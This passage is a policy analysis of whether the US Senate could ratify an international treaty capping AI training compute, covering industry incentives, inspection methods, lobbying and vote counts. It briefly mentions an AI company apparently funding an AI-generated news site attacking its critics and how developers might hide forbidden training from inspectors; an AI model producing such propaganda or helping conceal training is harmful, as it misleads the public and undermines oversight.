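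Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the trade penalty that gave American chemical companies a reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes export controls to keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement. These controls would put pressure on countries that import chips but hardly any on the United States, since Nvidia is American.

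The cap would bind American and Chinese developers equally, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would therefore lose its lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### A cap on computing power

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its numerical settings through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly measures the computing power they used. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that took more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs that took between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

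Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Companies could continue running existing models.

The proposed limit is low. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or five times the limit. But training methods are improving, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match gpt-oss-120B within the limit after about a year and a half. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which would give companies and universities another reason to object.

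Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry but do not break those costs down by type of company. The rules in the table come from their draft, but the gains and losses are inferences.

| Firm | Main rule in the draft | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed developer, which keeps its models' settings secret | No training above the cap; existing models stay in use | No newcomer could overtake it with a larger model; lower training costs | Its next generation of models; perhaps some trade secrets |
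| Open-weight developer | Same cap; approval for medium-sized training | Leading rivals would stop pulling ahead | Little chance of matching models that rivals trained before the cap |
| Chip maker | Authorities track new chips from the factory | Continued sales for running existing models; demand for chips with built-in monitoring | Sales for large-scale training and to countries outside the treaty |
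| Cloud provider, which rents out computing power | Inspectors in its data centres | Customers that no longer wanted to keep chips of their own | Training contracts; customers who value privacy |
| Firm that only uses AI | None, if it rents its computing power | Stable products and more time to adapt | Better models that it would otherwise have had |

Cloud providers may be the closest AI counterpart to the chemical plants that gained from the 1997 treaty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing power instead, which would bring cloud providers more business. But he also notes that data centre investors assume AI will keep improving. If it stopped improving, a provider could lose more on half-empty data centres than it gained from new customers.

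A leading closed developer would not necessarily lose money under a cap on training. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers each earn $10 billion a year before training costs and each spend $8 billion on training to keep up with the other. Under a cap, both could keep the full $10 billion, as long as customers kept paying for the same models. A developer would do better without the cap only if further training raised its earnings above $18 billion. Investors who expect much faster growth than that would want the race to continue.

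### What developers could add to a campaign

The chemical industry could tell senators what inspections were like because its members had hosted several. AI developers could do the same, and senators would need the evidence more because many methods for checking an AI treaty are still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the tools for a worldwide treaty need at least six to eight years of research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses whether such tools are technically feasible but leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, the ones companies know most about.

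One method Scher describes is to repeat part of a data centre's work. The owner lists the jobs its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a small sample elsewhere to check that the results match. If the owner had disguised one job in 20 and inspectors repeated 50 at random, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one disguised job. But inspectors need the company's code and data to repeat a job. A trial at a working data centre could show how much inspectors would learn from the code and data, and whether a company could tolerate that.

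Developers have some experience relevant to a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that they often report voluntarily to government AI safety institutes and work with private evaluators of their models. However, testing a model that a company has handed over is easier than checking that the company has not trained another in secret. According to Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes*, the OPCW also wants AI companies to engage with it, though its concern is that people could use AI to design toxic chemicals.

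An endorsement could also help a Republican senator answer the charge of crippling an American industry. Nolan reported in July that the developers wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The senator could cite that position when voting for a treaty that met it. The endorsement would help more if it came from a company that employed people in the senator's state and was not known for helping Democrats. Anthropic, whose super PAC network had more success with Democrats in 2026, might therefore be less useful than a manufacturer that uses AI.

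The companies might ask for something in return for their support that weakened the treaty. One of the 28 conditions of 1997 required the president to certify that no samples from an inspection would leave the United States. Krepon and colleagues thought the condition might have been meant to protect business and security secrets, and warned that China, Russia and Iran would probably copy it. A similar condition in an AI treaty might forbid inspectors to take data out of an American data centre. If China adopted the same rule, its developers could more easily hide forbidden training.

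### Why senators might distrust the endorsement

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that would shut out competitors, and some rules might well do so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

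David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who make this charge about OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings on open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Republican senators are more likely to listen to someone close to Trump than to either company.

The charge is stronger against some treaties than others. A leading developer would lose little under a licensing system it could easily satisfy, so senators would learn little from its support for one. Its support for a cap on its own next model would be more believable, though critics could still say it wanted to freeze its lead.

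Voters' distrust of the companies is harder to measure, because the 2026 exit polls covered views of the technology, not the firms. Voters who fear AI might welcome a treaty but dislike developers' involvement in it. A campaign could reduce this problem by having developers testify about inspections while retired officers, scientists and clergy made the public appeals. Distrust need not defeat a treaty. Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention raised similar suspicions about large chemical companies in 1997 and lost.

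### How developers could oppose a treaty

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they have against regulation. He argues that their leaders got where they are partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from it. He also warns that companies could use their own models to influence public opinion, and cites an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics.

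AI developers' most persuasive argument against a treaty would probably be that China would cheat. That argument is weakest for large data centres, which would be hard to hide. Scher points out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. He is less sure that inspectors could find smaller centres, and he calls verifying research bans one of the weak points of his plan.

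Opponents could also cite the record of existing inspectorates. Lawfare, a website on national security law, examined how the nuclear and chemical inspectorates had dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and warned that plans for AI must take those inspectorates' difficulties into account. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power protected the suspect. China is itself a great power. The researchers propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would make it harder to spare China, but it would also open American data centres to inspection, and their owners might object.

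Election spending could reinforce these arguments. The industry's super PACs did badly in close races in 2026, so senators may not be very afraid of a threat to unseat them. But opponents of a treaty could seek votes from senators in safe seats who already disliked international agreements.

A divided industry would help a treaty's opponents. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the treaty, a senator who wanted to vote no could quote a chip maker or an open-weight developer, just as opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention quoted small chemical companies in 1997.

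The leading developers would find it awkward to oppose a treaty outright after asking the government for tools to slow AI down. It would be easier to support the idea of a treaty but object to each draft, much as American drug companies did with inspections for biological weapons. The developers' current positions would readily allow this, because they disagree about who should regulate AI. Amodei has proposed a government agency, Altman an international forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision.

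AI developers have already disagreed over legislation. Axios reported that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Both companies can truthfully say they support safety laws, and either may have good reasons for its choice. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a company with honest technical objections from one that is stalling. Senators could test which it is by asking the company to write down the inspection terms it would accept.

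### Stopping a treaty before it reaches the Senate

A company would need 34 senators to defeat a treaty in a vote, but it could prevent the vote by persuading the president not to sign or submit the treaty. The gun lobby's opposition probably helped to keep the Arms Trade Treaty from the Senate for more than three years. AI developers would also have influence because negotiators would rely on them to explain how data centres work. Developers could delay trial inspections, or win so many exemptions that officials no longer thought the treaty worth having.

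Delay alone could make a treaty's limit on training compute much less effective. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year during a four-year wait like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end, a model trained at the limit could match one that would have taken 81 times the limit at the start. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold, so the limit could become outdated much faster. Negotiators could lower it, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller clusters of chips, and more companies would have reason to complain.

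However, companies do not control the government, as its 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed. Barnett considers company influence an obstacle that governments could reverse, but he thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. For now, a company that dislikes the idea of a treaty needs to do little to prevent one, because President Trump already opposes global rules.

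### The votes in the next Senate

Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44 in the Senate that convenes in January 2027 (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). The Democratic total includes two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). If all 100 senators voted and every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would need votes from 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators. The next table applies the Republican support for four earlier treaties to the new Senate.

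| Earlier vote | Republicans voting yes | Same share of 44 Republicans | Total with all 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 59 |
| Disability rights convention, 2012 | 17% | 8 | 64 |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 15 | 71 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 |

A Democratic president was in office for all four votes. The new Senate sits only until January 2029, and Trump will be president throughout if he serves his full term, so it could vote on a new AI treaty only if he submitted one. In earlier decades, treaties signed by Republican presidents usually won about nine in ten Republican votes. If 40 of the 44 Republicans supported Trump's treaty, he would still need 27 Democrats, some of whom might think his terms too weak or be unwilling to give him a victory.

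He would also need the majority leader to schedule a vote. The Rio Times' *Democrats Win Senate by Flipping Seven Seats* (2026) lists Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, as the likely leader. In 1997 Trent Lott used the same power to get concessions from a president of the other party.

A future Democratic president would face a different problem. The 2028 elections will change the Senate, but if the numbers stayed the same, the president would need 11 Republican votes, which would be hard to find. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Senate has fewest split delegations since direct elections began* (2026) counts ten states that will have one senator from each party. If all ten Republicans from those states joined all 56 Democrats, a treaty would get 66 votes, one short of two thirds. The other 34 Republicans, just enough to block a treaty, come from states with two Republican senators.

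Even the ten would be a mixed group. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, whose fellow senator is a Democrat, is the 13th most conservative member of the outgoing Senate on the scale Pew uses. Susan Collins of Maine, who voted for New START, lost her seat in November. She was the only Republican senator from a state that Kamala Harris won in 2024 (Stanton and Bickerton 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Some Democrats might waver too, because the party won seats in Texas, Kansas and other states that Trump carried. If three Democrats voted no, the treaty would need 14 Republicans.

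No senator has yet had an AI treaty text to judge, so earlier campaigns are the only guide to which endorsers might matter. For Republicans, Trump's view would probably count most, followed by the views of colleagues they trust on defence. Retired commanders might come next, along with the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who could reassure conservatives who distrust the developers.

Democrats deciding whether to support a Trump treaty might listen more to scientists, trade unions and former officials such as Susan Rice. Companies that use AI but don't develop it could speak to senators of both parties, since they employ people in every state and would lose less from a cap than developers. But they would also gain less from a cap, so they might not campaign hard.
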